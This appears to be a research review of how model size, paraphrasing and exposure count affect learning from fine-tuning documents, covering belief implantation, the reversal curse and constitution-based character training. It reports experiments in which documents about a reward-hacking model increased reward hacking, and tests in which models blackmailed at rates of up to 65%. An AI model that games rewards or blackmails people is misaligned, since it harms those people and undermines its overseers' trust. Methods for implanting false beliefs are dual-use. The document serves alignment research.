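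In the reward-hacking experiment, the effect of model size depended on what was measured. Documents about a reward-hacking Claude made the models reason more about maximizing their reward, especially the larger models. In XL, the largest of the four models, such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 7.3% of responses. Actual reward hacking also rose in XL, from 4.7% to 9.1%, but it did not rise in the next largest model, and Hu and colleagues do not know why.

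These experiments compared how strongly a fixed amount of text affects models of different sizes, but did not measure how much text each size needs. If more documents always strengthen the effect, a larger model that shows a stronger effect should need fewer documents to reach the same score. A flat trend across model sizes is harder to interpret, especially near the maximum score, because 40,000 documents may be many more than any of the models needed.

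When the training text contains a false claim, a larger model may assign a higher probability to the true fact, which would make the false claim harder to teach. If the larger model also learns more from each document, the two effects could cancel out and produce a flat trend. A completely new fact doesn't contradict one the model has already learned, so larger models may have a bigger advantage in learning new facts than these results suggest.

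Slocum and colleagues also found that the same 70B model needed several times as many exposures when they trained fewer parameters. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With the smallest possible set, one pass over the 40,000 documents worked much worse than with their usual, larger set, but ten passes restored strong belief.

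### Reading a text versus training on it

Rewording would probably matter little if frontier models could draw conclusions from training text as easily as they do from a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether they can by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

One dataset tested the reversal curse. For the tested celebrities, all fictional, the training sentences gave the name and then a description, such as a film the person directed. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. The fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose the names of other celebrities that had come after their descriptions in training. The same model was almost always right when it had the whole dataset in its prompt.

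The advantage of reading was smaller on the other datasets. One had 2,200 short articles about an invented system of animals and objects, with made-up words in place of real ones. Fine-tuning on these articles did somewhat better than chance on reversed statements, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. When the training text gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest, even reading helped very little.

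The researchers then used the model's ability to use text in its prompt to improve the training data. They had a language model reword and reverse each sentence, so that "femp are more dangerous than glon" could become "glon are less dangerous than femp". They also gave it the full dataset and had it write conclusions that followed from combining the documents. Adding these statements to the original text for fine-tuning gave much better results, often better than putting the original text in the prompt. It also improved answers to reworded questions about facts already stated in the training text.

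The added statements also helped Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model. It was worse at using a long prompt, and on some tests it did better after ordinary fine-tuning than with the text in its prompt. This suggests that larger models are better at reasoning from a prompt but still benefit from training text that spells out the conclusions. However, two models from one family can't establish a trend, and both are now more than two years old. The made-up words may also have made it harder to answer from the prompt, since the model did much worse at this when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words.

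### Documents about character and values

Kutasov and colleagues provide the clearest curve for a developer's own models. They trained Claude models on increasing amounts of text about Claude's constitution. Training on more than 300 million tokens, including some fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the rate of blackmail in their tests from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried. A version that emphasized the stories more reduced it from 65% to 19%.

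The curve doesn't show the effect of quantity alone. The smaller sets of documents were not random samples of the larger ones, although the researchers doubt that this made a noticeable difference. The curve also doesn't separate the effect of more exposures from the effect of more varied documents.

The rate kept falling long after the 1 to 5 million tokens that were enough for a model to start believing a false claim. One likely reason, and perhaps the main one, is that a constitution contains many ideas. The 2026 revision has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues designed each document to focus on a small part of the constitution. If they had divided 300 million tokens evenly among 39 sections, each would have received about 8 million, less than the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used for a single claim. The blackmail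 test is also demanding, because the documents don't describe the test situation and the model has to apply general principles to it.

The format of the text also mattered. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the content of the constitution better from documents about it than from the same documents converted into conversations. But Slocum and colleagues found that conversations could implant a false claim as well as documents could if the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation, not only the assistant's replies.

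Documents are usually only one part of this training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained a model on documents describing a constitution's rules, then on example answers that follow the rules, and finally with 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the rules. When every stage teaches the same character, we can't tell from the finished model's behavior how many documents it needed.

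### Why there is no direct scaling curve

Plotting a scaling curve requires the size of each model, which the developers of frontier models don't publish. Names such as Haiku and Sonnet suggest an order but not how much larger one model is than another. Models from different generations also differ in training data and methods, and the effects of those differences could be mistaken for an effect of size.

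Outside researchers can fine-tune some of these models through the developers' services, but the services limit how they can train. Wang and colleagues had to present each document to OpenAI's models as the assistant's reply to a one-word message. This implanted beliefs more strongly than ordinary document training but did more damage to the models' general abilities. A difference between a GPT model and a Llama model could therefore come from the training method instead of size. Outside researchers also can't search a closed model's training data to check that a fact is new to it.

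Openly available models avoid many of these problems. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varies the amount of training from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and GLM-4.5-Air. Each model trains on documents that describe a fact, rule or motivation, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. It then goes through the same training on instructions and on examples of the final task. This is close to the experiment that would answer the question, because it varies the amount of text widely in more than one model. But the larger Gemma model is only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and GLM-4.5-Air has a different design that uses only about 12 billion of its roughly 106 billion parameters for each token. With these three models, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of design.

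### An experiment that would supply the curve

A developer could measure the curve with at least four models that share a design and training data but differ widely in size. Wang and colleagues tested such a family at Anthropic. The developer would invent several thousand facts and randomly assign each one a number of exposures, from about 10 to 3,000, and a number of wordings, such as one, ten, a hundred or a new wording for every exposure. All the facts could go into a single training run for each model, which would keep the cost down.

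No update would include more than one document about the same fact. Every model would have the same batch size, ordinary text, spacing between exposures and amount of training after the last exposure. The researchers would need to repeat the runs with the best learning rate for each size, because a shared rate may favor some sizes. They should also try a smaller batch, since Lee and colleagues found that large batches removed most of the benefit of paraphrases. The tests would cover verbatim recall, fact recall and action, before and after the training that turns the model into an assistant.

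Testing character would need separate runs, because one model can't easily learn several conflicting characters. It would also need a control, because training on thousands of machine-written documents can change a model whatever they are about. *Constitutional adapters* has a good control, with documents that come from a fictional handbook on careful work. The handbook is similar to Claude's constitution in structure and tone but contains nothing about ethics or AI.

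If the exposure threshold falls as a power of model size, the results for each number of wordings *w* would fit

*T*₍w₎(*N*) = *C*₍w₎ × *N*^(−*β*₍w₎)

where *N* is model size, and *C*₍w₎ and *β*₍w₎ are fitted to the data. The value of rewording at a given size is then the number of exposures needed with copies divided by the number needed with *w* wordings:

*T*₍1₎(*N*) / *T*₍w₎(*N*) = (*C*₍1₎ / *C*₍w₎) × *N*^(*β*₍w₎ − *β*₍1₎)

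Rewording matters less in larger models if *β*₍1₎ is greater than *β*₍w₎, and more if it is smaller. For example, if a 1B model needs ten times as many exposures with copies as with varied text, and *β*₍1₎ exceeds *β*₍w₎ by 0.3, a 100B model would need only about 2.5 times as many. If copies never reach the target score, as with GPT-3 and the chatbot descriptions, the ratio of exposures is undefined, and the researchers would have to compare the scores at which copies and varied text level off.

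The exponents depend only on the ratios between model sizes, so a developer could publish the result without revealing any model's actual size, for example by reporting only that each model is four times as large as the one before.
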